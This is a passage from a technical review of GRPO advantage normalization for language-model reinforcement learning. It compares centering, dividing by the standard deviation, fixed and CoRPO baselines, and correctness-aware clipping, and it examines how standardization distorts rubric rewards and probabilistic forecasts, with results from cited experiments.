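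Removing differences in scale matters more for reward models than for answer checks, whose rewards are always 0 or 1. Niu and colleagues show that the loss used to train reward models on comparisons keeps falling as the gap between the scores of the preferred and rejected answers widens, so the loss sets no limit on the range of scores. Shao and colleagues tried a version of GRPO in which they kept retraining the reward model as the main model improved. Each retraining could have changed the spread of the reward model's scores, and dividing by the group's standard deviation would cancel such a change.

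With right-or-wrong rewards, dividing by the standard deviation can't change the balance between mixed groups much unless the groups are large. In groups of eight, the division scales up one mixed group at most about 1.5 times as much as another. This range widens with group size. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* gives a largest scaling factor of up to about 10 for groups of 64 to 128. In DeepSeekMath's groups of 64, the division would scale up a lone success four times as much as a success in an evenly split group.

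The optimizer provides some of the same benefit. Most developers train language models with Adam, which divides each parameter's step by a running average of the size of its recent gradients. If a developer multiplies every reward in a run by ten, the gradients and their running averages both become ten times as large, so the steps stay the same. Hou points out that Adam therefore cancels an overall rescaling. Dividing by the group's standard deviation is still useful when the scale differs between prompts. The overall reward scale can also matter if the loss includes a KL penalty with a fixed strength, or if the training program caps the size of the gradient.

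#### Extra weight on very easy and very hard prompts

Dividing by the standard deviation adds the extra weight that produces the arcsine objective. A developer might want this weight on hard prompts because it gives a rare success a stronger effect.

But the division gives the same extra weight to prompts that the model has nearly mastered. *Enhancing Multi-Modal LLMs Reasoning via Difficulty-Aware Group Normalization* (2026), a study of models that reason about images and text, counted both cases during training with eight rollouts per prompt:

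| Training step | Mixed groups | One correct, seven wrong | Seven correct, one wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 323 | 78 | 41 |
| 30 | 322 | 51 | 66 |
| 60 | 306 | 51 | 82 |

These lopsided groups made up 37 percent of the mixed groups at the start and 43 percent at step 60, when most of them had a single failure. The study treats the extra weight on both kinds of group as a source of instability. The counts show how often the extra weight applies, but not whether it helps or harms.

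#### Mixing tasks with different scales

Developers often train a model on several tasks at once. According to Wang and colleagues, R1's last round of reinforcement learning combined rule-based rewards for reasoning with reward models for helpfulness and safety. The R1 developers also added a reward for language consistency, equal to the fraction of words in the target language.

Suppose half the rollouts on a mathematics prompt score 0 and half score 1, while half the rollouts on a writing prompt score 0.6 and half score 0.7. Dividing each group's centered scores by the group's own standard deviation gives advantages of the same size on both prompts. With centering alone, or with one divisor for the whole batch, the advantages on the mathematics prompt would be ten times as large as those on the writing prompt.

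Equal weight is convenient when the developer doesn't know how to compare the two scales. But if both scores already have a meaningful unit, the smaller spread in the writing scores may mean the writing answers really differ less. A developer could also choose one fixed multiplier for each task, which would balance the tasks but keep the differences between prompts within a task.

Dividing by the standard deviation can also matter when one prompt has several rewards. In a tool-use experiment in *GDPO* (2026), a 1.5-billion-parameter model used the correct format 76 percent of the time after ordinary GRPO training, and never after training without the division.

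#### Errors in the checker

Subtracting the mean removes a judge's uniform leniency. If a judge also compresses the scale, so that scores of 0.2 and 0.8 become 0.4 and 0.6, dividing by the standard deviation cancels the compression.

Hou extends this argument to random errors. If a checker reverses 10 percent of its verdicts, correct rollouts average 0.9 and wrong ones 0.1. Hou argues that standardization cancels both the shift of 0.1 and the shrinking of the gap from 1 to 0.8, leaving only some random variation.

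That argument works for the shift but not for the factor, because reversed verdicts don't compress the rewards in a group, which are still 0s and 1s. At a pass rate of 0.5, the standard deviation in a large group stays at 0.5. A correct rollout receives an advantage of +1 nine times in ten and −1 otherwise, which averages 0.8. At a pass rate of 0.1, the errors raise the standard deviation from 0.30 to 0.38, and the expected update from that prompt falls to about 62 percent of its size with a perfect checker. Adam can make up for a gradient that is smaller overall, but not for one that shrinks more on some prompts than on others.

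Hou's experiments still show that training tolerates a moderate number of random errors. Training with a perfect checker raised a 1-billion-parameter model's score on GSM8K from 18.3 to 44.4 percent. With 10 percent of the verdicts reversed, two runs gained 91 and 106 percent as much. When Hou instead used the same faulty checker to pick the best of 32 answers from the untrained model, the improvement was only 57 percent of the possible gain. This is probably because training averages the errors over thousands of rollouts, while choosing one answer depends on a few verdicts.

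Standardization doesn't help when the reward measures the wrong thing. A checker that rewarded only the answer's format did far more damage, leaving 30 and 16 percent of the gain.

### Does the division improve results?

Hou also compared several versions of the advantage formula on GSM8K. The experiments trained OLMo-2-0425-1B, a 1-billion-parameter model, on 32 questions per step, with eight rollouts per question. After 80 steps, the standard version reached 52.6 percent accuracy. A version without the division, which also averaged differently over the length of answers, reached 52.9 and 54.4 percent in two runs.

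The four modified versions averaged between 49.7 and 53.7 percent. Hou describes the differences as within the variation between runs, but the four-point gap between the best and worst versions is more than twice the largest difference between two runs of the same version. The small advantage of the version without division is much weaker evidence of a real difference. Each version had only two runs of 80 steps, and accuracy was still changing at the end, so the experiment can't rule out a moderate effect in either direction or one that appears later.

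Larger experiments on verifiable rewards also found little difference. *Magistral* (2025), the paper on Mistral's reasoning model, compared dividing by the standard deviation of each group, dividing by that of each minibatch (the part of a batch used for one update), and not dividing at all. The choice did not significantly affect benchmark results or how quickly the answers grew longer. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) found that the division neither helped nor harmed training on right-or-wrong mathematics rewards.

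In the largest study, *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), Khatri, Madaan and colleagues used more than 400,000 GPU-hours in total. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems, with 16 rollouts per prompt, and fitted a curve to its pass rate as computation increased. The curve separates how fast the model improves from the pass rate at which it would level off. After subtracting the group mean from each reward, they compared dividing by the group's standard deviation, dividing by the batch's, and not dividing.

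All three performed similarly. Khatri and colleagues chose the batch's standard deviation because it was theoretically sound and marginally better. They conclude that normalization mainly affects how efficiently training uses computation, not how well the model can eventually perform. Other details mattered much more. For example, using higher numerical precision in the model's last layer raised the estimated final pass rate from 0.52 to 0.61.

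These results fit the narrow range of multipliers for right-or-wrong rewards. With groups of 16, the division scales up one mixed group at most about twice as much as another. Khatri and colleagues' comparison doesn't test whether centering helps, because every version kept it.

Some studies did find an effect. In *Part I: Tricks or Traps?*, Liu, Liu and colleagues trained models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on problems of different difficulty. They report that when the rewards in a group were nearly all the same, as often happens with easy problems, training was more stable and effective without dividing by the group's standard deviation. They recommend subtracting the group's mean but dividing by the standard deviation of the whole batch. They also found that this method, combined with a change in how the loss averages over tokens, outperformed standard GRPO on average over six mathematics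 benchmarks.

*How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) tested the effect of dividing by the standard deviation on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. A 1.5-billion-parameter model reached an average accuracy of 0.85 without this division and 0.60 with it. A 3-billion-parameter model reached 0.84 without it and 0.86 with it. The study concludes that the division generally hurts, but the larger model's results don't support that.

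## Can a bad answer be reinforced because the rest of its group was worse?

Suppose four rollouts for one prompt earn rubric scores of 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, and the developer considers anything below 0.5 unacceptable. The group mean is 0.2, so subtracting it gives the 0.4 rollout an advantage of +0.2, and dividing by the standard deviation raises that to +1.63. GRPO then reinforces an unacceptable answer because the other three were worse.

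Garg, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *CoRPO* (first titled *The Peril of Preference*) that a failed rollout should never have a positive advantage. They say GRPO breaks this rule mostly early in training and on hard tasks, where most rollouts fail.

The objection applies only to graded scores. With right-or-wrong rewards, a wrong rollout scores 0 and the group mean is never below 0, so its advantage can't be positive.

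### Two remedies

The simplest remedy is to use the pass mark as the baseline, so that rollouts below it have a negative advantage and rollouts above it have a positive one. But once all the rollouts pass, a fixed baseline reinforces the mediocre ones along with the best.

Garg and colleagues therefore propose Correctness-Relative Policy Optimization (CoRPO), which uses whichever is higher, the pass mark or the group mean:

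b = max(pass mark, group mean)

The table shows the advantages for the failing group above and for a group in which every rollout passes. Both calculations use a pass mark of 0.5 and do not divide by the standard deviation.

| Scores | Group mean as baseline | Fixed baseline of 0.5 | CoRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 | −0.1, −0.1, 0, +0.2 | −0.4, −0.4, −0.3, −0.1 | −0.4, −0.4, −0.3, −0.1 |
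| 0.6, 0.6, 0.8, 1.0 | −0.15, −0.15, +0.05, +0.25 | +0.1, +0.1, +0.3, +0.5 | −0.15, −0.15, +0.05, +0.25 |

CoRPO acts like the fixed baseline in the first group and like ordinary centering in the second. It also reinforces a lone success less than centering does. If the scores are 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.8, the 0.8 rollout gets +0.5 from centering but only +0.3 from CoRPO. CoRPO keeps bad answers from being reinforced, but it still gives the two acceptable answers that scored 0.6 a negative advantage.

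### The experiment with verifiers

Garg and colleagues tested CoRPO by training Qwen3-8B to judge other models' work. The model read a question and two candidate answers, one correct and one incorrect, and rated each −2, −1, 1 or 2. Its reward depended on how far it rated the correct answer above the incorrect one:

| Lead of the correct answer | Reward |
|---|---|
| 3 or 4 points | 1 |
| 1 or 2 points | 0.5 |
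| A tie, or behind by 1 or 2 points | −1 |
| Behind by 3 or 4 points | −2 |

The pass mark was 0, so a rollout passed if it rated the correct answer higher. The researchers trained one pair of models on 4,890 programming examples, with 8 rollouts per prompt, and another pair on 3,507 mathematics examples, with 16 per prompt.

In one programming example, a rollout rated the correct answer −1 and the incorrect one 1, and received a reward of −1. The group mean was −1.125, as it would be if seven rollouts received −1 and one received −2. Subtracting the mean gave this wrong verdict an advantage of +0.125, while CoRPO gave it −1. In one batch from early in GRPO training, 18 percent of the rollouts failed but still had a positive advantage.

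These failures differ only in how confidently the model was wrong. GRPO was reinforcing less confident errors over more confident ones, which is arguably what a developer would want if no rollout gets the verdict right.

The table gives the results as percentages. Average accuracy is the mean over 16 attempts per problem, and pass@16 is the share of problems the model got right at least once.

| Trained on | Tested on | Average accuracy: GRPO | Average accuracy: CoRPO | pass@16: GRPO | pass@16: CoRPO |
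|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Programming | 67.1 | 65.5 | 87.8 | 87.2 |
| Programming | Mathematics | 60.2 | 61.7 | 88.8 | 90.1 |
| Mathematics | Mathematics | 63.0 | 61.5 | 89.3 | 88.4 |
| Mathematics | Programming | 47.0 | 47.2 | 83.4 | 83.9 |

CoRPO did slightly worse on the kind of task it was trained on and slightly better on the other kind. Garg and colleagues conclude that it generalizes better. They suggest that GRPO concentrates on solutions that are already likely under the model, while CoRPO relies mainly on penalties at first. The group mean was the baseline for only about 30 percent of rollouts early in CoRPO training, but for about 80 percent later.

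The differences are too small to support a firm conclusion. The test sets had 196 programming and 157 mathematics examples, so the 1.3-point gain in pass@16 on mathematics is about two problems. The differences on medium-difficulty problems are larger but don't follow a consistent pattern. After training on programming, CoRPO's average accuracy on these problems was 4.3 points lower than GRPO's in programming and 4.1 points higher in mathematics. After training on mathematics, CoRPO's accuracy was higher than GRPO's in both.

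In another run, with only four rollouts per prompt, CoRPO overtook GRPO after about 100 training steps on the kind of task the models hadn't trained on. Garg and colleagues suggest that CoRPO's baseline gives a more stable signal when the average of a small group is a poor estimate of the expected reward.

Other choices mattered more than the baseline. The CoRPO model's average in-domain accuracy was 37 percent when it rated answers on a scale from 0 to 10, compared with 56 percent on the four-point scale. Turning off weight decay, a standard setting that keeps parameters small, raised in-domain pass@16 from 83 to 89 percent after 200 steps, though longer training closed much of that gap.

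### Does the bad answer lose under a fixed threshold?

When an answer has a negative advantage, the update from that rollout makes the answer less likely, but updates from other rollouts also affect its probability. The objection is therefore wrong to assume that the answer must become less likely overall.

Take a simplified model that gives each complete answer y its own number θ(y), called a logit. A softmax turns the logits into probabilities by making π(y) proportional to e^θ(y), so raising one answer's logit lowers the probability of all the others. *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits* (2024) writes out the policy-gradient update for this model. If the model samples y, which scores R(y), and the learning rate is η, the changes are

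sampled answer: +η (1 − π(y)) (R(y) − b)

every other answer y′: −η π(y′) (R(y) − b)

Penalizing a sampled answer therefore raises the logits of all the others. Averaging over which answer the model happens to sample gives

expected change in θ(y) = η π(y) (R(y) − V)

where V is the expected score on the prompt. The baseline b has cancelled. *An Alternate Policy Gradient Estimator for Softmax Policies* (2021) gives the same expression for the exact gradient. An answer's logit rises on average whenever its score is above V, even if the baseline is a pass mark far above both.

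Suppose the model can give only four answers, each with probability 0.25, and they score 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4. The expected score is 0.2. With a learning rate of 1, the logit of the answer that scores 0.4 changes as follows:

| Answer the model samples | Baseline of 0.2 | Baseline of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| First answer scoring 0.1 | +0.025 | +0.1 |
| Second answer scoring 0.1 | +0.025 | +0.1 |
| Answer scoring 0.2 | 0 | +0.075 |
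| Answer scoring 0.4 | +0.15 | −0.075 |
| Average | +0.05 | +0.05 |

With the higher baseline, the best of the bad answers becomes less likely when the model samples it, but its probability rises more when the model samples the others. The average change is the same under either baseline. If better answers exist and training makes them more common, V eventually rises above 0.4, and this answer then becomes less likely on average under either baseline.

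CoRPO's baseline is not strictly valid, because the group mean includes the score of the rollout being evaluated. But changing one rollout's score changes the mean of a group of G rollouts by only 1/G of that amount. In the expected update, the gap between two scores therefore keeps at least (G − 1)/G of its full size, or 87.5 percent with eight rollouts. Ordinary centering keeps exactly (G − 1)/G, so the two methods have nearly the same expected update.

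To avoid reinforcing a bad answer just because the rest of its group was worse, a developer has to change the reward, for example by scoring every failed answer 0. The model then learns nothing from partial credit on prompts where every rollout fails.

### What can still differ?

The equality holds for the average update, but a real model samples only a few of its possible answers before each update. Centered advantages add up to zero, so in the softmax model they don't change the logits of unsampled answers. With a pass mark of 0.5, the advantages in the failing group add up to −1.2. This negative total shifts probability towards answers the model didn't sample, which may be better or worse.

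Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond variance reduction*, show that this can change which answer training settles on. Their problem had three possible answers, worth 1, 0.7 and 0, and the starting model gave the best one a probability of about 0.6 percent. They compared two baselines, one 0.5 above the value that minimizes gradient noise and the other 0.5 below it, so that both produced equally noisy gradients. With the lower baseline, some of the 15 runs settled permanently on the answer worth 0.7. With the higher baseline, every run found the best answer, though sometimes more slowly.

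Chung and colleagues explain that a low baseline makes most advantages positive, so training reinforces whatever the model happens to sample, and the model then samples it again. A high baseline makes the model more likely to try something else. This supports Garg and colleagues' argument that a pass mark above the group mean helps a failing model explore.

But subtracting the expected reward, which the group mean estimates, also led every run in this example to the best answer. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) proves this more generally for the same type of algorithm, given a suitable learning rate. It attributes the benefit to less aggressive updates rather than to lower variance. Both papers mainly study natural policy gradient, which makes much larger changes than GRPO does when the model samples a rare answer, so GRPO may be less likely to get stuck.

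Clipping can also cause differences, because the sign of the advantage determines whether GRPO limits increases or decreases in a token's probability, and changing the baseline can change that sign. This matters only when training makes several updates from one batch, since the probabilities have not yet changed at the first update. Garg and colleagues made only one update per batch, so clipping can't explain their results.

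#### Filtering out silent groups

Garg and colleagues also discarded groups in which every rollout has the same reward. When the group's mean reward is subtracted, every advantage in such a group is zero, so discarding it removes only zeros. But if a fixed threshold is subtracted instead, a group of identical failures has negative advantages, and discarding it changes the average update.

Suppose 95 percent of the rollouts on a prompt score −2, 5 percent score −1, and the pass mark is 0. About two thirds of groups of eight contain only −2s, and the program discards them. In the remaining groups, about 15 percent of the rollouts score −1, three times their share of the model's output. Every rollout in these groups is penalized for scoring below the pass mark, so the −1 answers receive far more than their share of the penalties. On average, the update makes the −1 answers less likely and the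 −2 answers more likely.

Without filtering, the −1 answers would gain on average. Filtering prevents this here, but only by moving the model towards the worse answer. Garg and colleagues' results don't show how often this happened in their training runs.

### Why did a fixed baseline of 0.5 hurt elsewhere?

In Niu and colleagues' experiment, replacing the group mean with 0.5 made GRPO less stable and less accurate. Answers were scored only as right or wrong, so subtracting the group mean could never reinforce a failed answer. The fixed baseline therefore had no such error to correct, but it added noise on prompts with high pass rates.

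CoRPO avoids most of that noise by switching back to the group mean as its baseline once that mean exceeds the pass mark. In a group with seven correct rollouts out of eight, Niu and colleagues' baseline stays at 0.5, while CoRPO's would be 0.875. The two experiments also covered different cases. Niu and colleagues trained and tested on mathematics. CoRPO did slightly worse than GRPO when its test tasks matched its training tasks, and its gains came when they differed, which Niu and colleagues' baseline test didn't cover.

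A third experiment, with right-or-wrong rewards, found that a fixed baseline helped, but further results from it make the benefit look smaller. In Nie and colleagues' main comparison on GSM8K with groups of four, the fixed baseline led standardization by 45 points, and the untrained model solved only about a quarter of the test problems. They also sampled many answers to 200 of these problems, allowing up to 512 tokens per answer, whereas training had stopped answers at 256. The average accuracy of single samples was then much higher:

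| Model | Average accuracy of single samples |
|---|---|
| Untrained | 81.4% |
| Standardized | 85.3% |
| Fixed baseline | 93.2% |

The untrained model could therefore already solve most of the problems, which suggests that much of the 45-point gap came from learning to finish answers in the expected form. The fixed baseline still leads by 8 points here, but this test used only one trained model per method.

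The advantage didn't carry over reliably to harder problems. On MATH-500, with groups of eight, the three standardized runs scored between 32.0 and 32.8 percent. The three fixed-baseline runs scored 43.4, 21.4 and 23.2 percent, for an average of 29.3 percent.

### Limiting the advantage by correctness

Niu and colleagues use a compromise that keeps the group mean but limits what it can do to a rollout. They call it correctness-aware advantage clipping. After computing the advantages as usual, the program applies a different limit to correct and incorrect answers:

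correct answer: max(A, −0.001)

incorrect answer: min(A, +0.001)

A correct answer can still gain a lot from being better than the others, but it loses almost nothing from being worse. An incorrect answer can lose a lot but gains almost nothing directly. Applied to the centered advantages in the two example groups, with 0.5 as the pass mark, the rule gives:

| Scores | Centered | After clipping |
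|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 | −0.1, −0.1, 0, +0.2 | −0.1, −0.1, 0, +0.001 |
| 0.6, 0.6, 0.8, 1.0 | −0.15, −0.15, +0.05, +0.25 | −0.001, −0.001, +0.05, +0.25 |

Unlike CoRPO, this rule also protects the acceptable answers that score 0.6. It also changes the expected update more than a new baseline does, because it shrinks some differences between scores and leaves others unchanged. In the softmax model with four equally likely answers, a group with one of each raises the logit of the 0.4 answer by 0.05 with centering and by 0.013 after clipping. The answer still gains because the penalties on the two worst answers push probability towards it. After clipping, though, it gains barely more than the answer that scored 0.2, so the model learns little about which of the two is better.

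Niu and colleagues needed the rule because their method adds a small bonus to the correctness reward, based on how a ranking model orders the rollouts. When every answer in a group is correct, the bonus makes their rewards differ, so the lowest-ranked answers get negative advantages. They found that too large a bonus lowered accuracy and that clipping reduced the harm.

One of their control experiments suggests that the order of the answers may matter less than expected. GRPO averaged 36.3 percent on four mathematics benchmarks. A version that ranked correct answers above incorrect ones, but otherwise ordered them at random, reached 37.5 percent, and the ranking model reached 38.0 percent. If the random version also used clipping, this could explain part of its gain. Clipping leaves almost only penalties when every answer in a group is wrong, and almost only rewards when every answer is right.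 The sign of the total advantage then depends on correctness, even in groups that would provide no training signal under GRPO.

### Are silent rubric groups good or bad?

Whether a fixed threshold would help in silent groups depends on whether those groups are failing or succeeding. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric*, measured this for rubric rewards. They trained Qwen3-8B to write both answers and rubrics, and a frozen 1.7-billion-parameter judge gave each answer one overall score under the rubric. The table compares their silent groups with those in one of Nie and colleagues' standardized runs on GSM8K. For the rubric scores, "low" means every answer in the group scored 0.2 or less, and "high" means every answer scored 0.8 or more.

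| Training | Groups that were silent | Silent groups with all answers wrong or low | Silent groups with all answers correct or high |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, 4 rollouts | 69.3% | 79% | 21% |
| Rubrics, 8 rollouts | 24.5% | 2.2% | 95.5% |

Of the 32,653 groups in the rubric figures, only about one in 200 was silent with low scores, so a threshold would have had very few uniform failures to penalize. In the high-scoring silent groups, a fixed baseline of 0.5 would reinforce every rollout by about the same amount, while CoRPO, like GRPO, would give every rollout an advantage of zero.

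In this run, good answers scoring below their group's average were a much more common problem than bad answers scoring above it, which is what Garg and colleagues object to. Every answer scored at least 0.8 in 75.4 percent of the groups, and in about two thirds of those groups the scores were not all equal. Centering would give at least one high-scoring answer a negative advantage in each of these unequal groups, which make up about half of all groups.

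A score of 0.8 from this judge doesn't guarantee a good answer, since small judges often give credit too easily and the model being trained wrote the rubrics. Chen, Jiang and colleagues conclude that the rubrics had become too easy for the improving model. They keep the baseline but exclude groups with little or no difference in scores from the model's updates. When the answers in an excluded group differ in content, they use the group to train the model to write rubrics that better separate those answers. Their full method averaged 73.0 percent on eight benchmarks, compared with 70.9 percent for a version that excluded such groups but didn't use them to improve the rubrics.

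## When does dividing by the group's spread change what the model learns?

With right-or-wrong rewards and groups of eight, dividing by the group's standard deviation multiplies the centered rewards by a factor that differs by at most about 1.5 times between groups containing both right and wrong answers. The factor can vary much more with graded scores. Suppose a rubric has ten equally weighted criteria, and seven of eight rollouts meet nine of them while the eighth meets all ten. The standard deviation is 0.033, so the division multiplies the centered scores by 30. If four rollouts met every criterion and four met none, it would multiply them by only 2. The best rollout in the first group gets an advantage of +2.65 for meeting one more criterion than the others, the same advantage as the only correct answer among eight attempts at a hard problem.

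In Chen, Jiang and colleagues' rubric run, about half of all groups had scores that were all between 0.8 and 1 but not all equal. The standard deviation of such a group can't exceed 0.1, so dividing by it would multiply the differences between scores by at least ten. The effect on training depends on what those small differences mean.

### Nearly equal scores from a noisy judge

A graded score is partly real quality and partly error. If the two are unrelated, the variance of a group's scores is roughly the variance of the real quality plus the variance of the errors. Two imaginary prompts show what the division does with this mixture:

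| | Prompt A | Prompt B |
|---|---|---|
| Spread of real quality | 0.30 | 0.01 |
| Spread of errors | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Share of the score variance that is real | 97% | 4% |
| Typical advantage, centered | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Typical advantage, standardized | 1 | 1 |

With centering alone, the nearly random advantages from prompt B are a sixth the size of the informative ones from prompt A. Dividing by each group's spread gives both prompts the same influence, which harms the batch as a whole. It doesn't make prompt B's own scores any noisier, because it scales quality and error by the same factor.

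*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* makes this argument and tests it on rewards from a preference-trained reward model. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 10,000 real user prompts, with eight rollouts per prompt. In some runs they used the reward model's quality score alone, and in others they multiplied it by a measure of how much each answer differed from the rest of its group in wording or meaning. The table shows win rates on AlpacaEval, where GPT-4o compared the answers with GPT-4 Turbo's, and the number of distinct answers the model gave when asked the same thing repeatedly.

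| Reward | Win rate: standardized | Win rate: centered | Distinct answers: standardized | Distinct answers: centered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | 48.7% | 52.6% | 2.08 | 2.28 |
| Quality × different wording | 48.5% | 53.8% | 2.79 | 3.59 |
| Quality × different meaning | 51.6% | 55.2% | 3.35 | 5.49 |

Removing the division improved results on both measures with all three rewards. On a separate creative-writing test, it raised scores by about 7 points with the first two rewards and lowered them by 0.9 points with the third, where the margin of error was 3 to 4 points. The same team found no effect with right-or-wrong mathematics rewards, as expected from the noise argument.

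But the experiment didn't measure how noisy the reward model was, and the gains could have other explanations. Preference training gives a one-point gap in reward the same meaning on every prompt, so dividing by the spread also discarded information about which prompts had large differences in quality. It also changed the size of the rewards relative to the KL penalty.

### One vote can count as much as forty

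A small difference in reward can also be real. In *Many Right Answers, One Training Example*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained models to recommend films, books and music to people who had asked for suggestions on Reddit. In the film data, an average of 5.3 people had replied to each request, mostly naming different titles. The model writes eight lists of 20 titles for each request. Each position in a list has its own reward, which the training program compares with the rewards for the same position in the other lists.

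One natural reward is the share of repliers who named the title. Suppose 40 people replied, and at some position one of eight lists has a title that one person named, while the other seven have titles that nobody named. The first list gets a reward of 0.025 and the others get zero. After division by the standard deviation (computed with G − 1), the first list has an advantage of +2.47, the same as if all 40 people had named its title. Li and colleagues prove that with n repliers, the division can amplify one person's vote n-fold.

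In one run, training with the averaged reward and the division broke down. The KL divergence of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model from its starting point rose from 0.6 to 47 after about 850 steps. But that run had no control on the length of the lists. With length control, a 2-billion-parameter Qwen model trained normally on the same reward, and dividing by the group's standard deviation did better than dividing by the batch's. The table shows recall, the percentage of the repliers' titles that appeared in the model's list:

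| Reward for a title | Batch standard deviation | Group standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Share of repliers who named it | 21.95 | 22.53 |
| 1 if anyone named it, otherwise 0 | 21.84 | 22.53 |

For the 0/1 reward, the choice of divisor made no clear difference on larger models, so Li and colleagues describe n-fold amplification as a worst case rather than as typical.

The amplification seems to have done so little harm partly because 88 percent of the suggested film titles were each named by only one person. If every successful title in a group has one supporter, the averaged reward is the 0/1 reward divided by the number of repliers, and standardization makes the two identical. Before reinforcement learning began, every successful title had one supporter in about three quarters of the comparisons in which any list succeeded. The number of supporters also seems to have carried little useful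 information, since a bonus for titles with two or more supporters didn't help. A title with one supporter is still a real suggestion, unlike a judge's marking error, so amplifying its reward gave the model something worth learning.

### Proper scoring rules

Forecasting is the clearest case in which the size of a score difference matters. A developer may want a model to say that an event has a 70 percent chance of happening, but can only observe whether the event happens. A proper scoring rule is a formula that compares a reported probability with the outcome so that reporting the true probability gives the best average score. The rule is strictly proper if every other report scores worse on average.

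Two common rules, written as rewards for a reported probability p, are:

log score: log p if the event happens, log(1 − p) if it doesn't

Brier score: −(1 − p)² if the event happens, −p² if it doesn't

The table gives log scores for an event whose true probability is 0.70:

| Reported probability | Event happens | Event doesn't happen | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | −0.69 | −0.69 | −0.69 |
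| 0.70 | −0.36 | −1.20 | −0.61 |
| 0.82 | −0.20 | −1.71 | −0.65 |
| 0.99 | −0.01 | −4.61 | −1.39 |

Raising the report from 0.70 to 0.82 gains 0.16 points in seven cases out of ten and loses 0.51 in the other three, so it lowers the average score. This result depends on the size of the gains relative to the losses. Multiplying every score by ten wouldn't change which report is best, but shrinking only the losses would make a higher report the best one.

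### How the division moves the best report

All the rollouts in a group forecast the same event, so the same outcome determines all their scores. If the event happened, the program divides by the spread of log p across the rollouts, called σ₁. If it didn't, the program divides by the spread of log(1 − p), called σ₀. Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, show that the expected advantage of a report p then becomes approximately

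(q / σ₁)(log p − μ₁) + ((1 − q) / σ₀)(log(1 − p) − μ₀)

where q is the true probability and μ₁ and μ₀ are the average scores under each outcome. With centering alone, the weights would be q and 1 − q, apart from the usual factor (G − 1)/G. The division changes them to q/σ₁ and (1 − q)/σ₀, so the model learns as if the event's probability were

(q / σ₁) / (q / σ₁ + (1 − q) / σ₀)

If the true probability is 0.70 and the spread is twice as large when the event doesn't happen, the best report is 0.70 / (0.70 + 0.15), or 0.82, even though the event happens only 70 percent of the time.

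The spreads differ because a confident report loses more when it is wrong than it gains when it is right. When the reports cluster near 0.70, a small difference between them changes the score about 2.3 times as much when the event does not happen as when it does. Near 0.90, the ratio is 9. Dividing by the spread therefore shrinks the penalty for overconfidence more as the reports rise, and the effective target keeps moving up.

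A group of two shows where this ends. Suppose the true probability is 0.70 and the two rollouts report 0.70 and 0.80. The table gives the advantage of the higher report:

| | Event happens (70%) | Event doesn't happen (30%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centered | +0.07 | −0.20 | −0.01 |
| Standardized | +1 | −1 | +0.40 |

Centering correctly makes the overconfident report less likely on average, while standardization makes it more likely. The +0.40 would be the same for any two different reports, such as 0.97 and 0.98, because standardizing a group of two preserves only which reward is higher. In larger groups, this is approximately true when the reports are close together. Whenever an event is more likely than not, standardization makes the higher reports more likely, however high they already are.

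This is a more serious change than the arcsine objective. Davis and Recht argued that, with right-or-wrong rewards, a model able to solve every prompt has the same optimum with or without the division. With forecasts, the division reweights the possible outcomes of a single prompt, so even a perfectly flexible model trained on one question would learn the wrong answer.

### Simulated events and gene experiments

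Bereket and Leskovec first tested this on 10,000 simulated questions in 20 categories. Each category had its own hidden probability of a "yes", and a minimal model learned to choose a forecast between 0.01 and 0.99 for each category. After training with standard GRPO, the model output 0.99 for every category with a true probability above 0.5 and 0.01 for every category with one below 0.5.

They then trained Qwen3-4B on results from a real experiment that used the gene-editing tool CRISPR. The model had to give the probability that reducing a gene's activity would strongly affect a particular pattern of gene expression in cells. The test questions were about genes it hadn't seen in training. Both training experiments used the log score as the reward.

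| Experiment | Advantage | Calibration error | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated | Standardized | 0.239 | 0.75 | 75% |
| Simulated | Centered | 0.002 | 0.82 | 75% |
| CRISPR | Standardized | 0.292 | 0.69 | 67% |
| CRISPR | Centered | 0.036 | 0.72 | 68% |

Calibration error is the average gap between the reported probabilities and how often the events happened. AUROC measures how well the forecasts rank events that happened above those that didn't. AUROC falls because the extreme reports no longer separate a likely event from a nearly certain one. Accuracy only measures how often the reports were on the right side of 50 percent, so a developer who tracked accuracy alone would have missed the problem.

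Models trained with PPO or the leave-one-out baseline, neither of which divided by the group's spread, were about as well calibrated as those trained with centering alone. In the simulation, Bereket and Leskovec also varied the clipping threshold and the number of updates per batch, and neither affected the result. The division is therefore the likely cause of the difference in calibration.

The CRISPR comparison may overstate the damage in practice. The standardized model's validation reward began to fall early in training, but the researchers evaluated a late checkpoint to see where its predictions would settle. A developer who chose the checkpoint with the best validation reward would probably have had a less overconfident model.

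### Forecasts with several outcomes

Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ALPHABET*, extend the analysis to events with more than two possible outcomes. In a very large group, outcome k has the effective probability

q̃(k) ∝ q(k) / (σ(k) + ε)

where q(k) is its true probability, σ(k) is the spread of the rollouts' scores when k occurs, and ε is the small constant in the divisor. The target stays correct only if every outcome has the same spread. Forecasts become too confident if the likelier outcomes have the smaller spreads, but other distortions are possible. Suppose three outcomes have true probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the first has twice the spread of the other two. The effective probabilities are 0.33, 0.40 and 0.27, so the division has changed the favourite.

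The experiments used GLM-4.5-Air, a model with 106 billion parameters, 12 billion of them active for each token. It worked as an agent that searched a news archive, read articles and then forecast events from Polymarket, a prediction market. The researchers trained it on 1,028 events with either the Brier score or the log score as the reward, each with and without dividing by the group's spread. The test covered 230 later events, each forecast on several dates, for a total of 3,188 forecasts.

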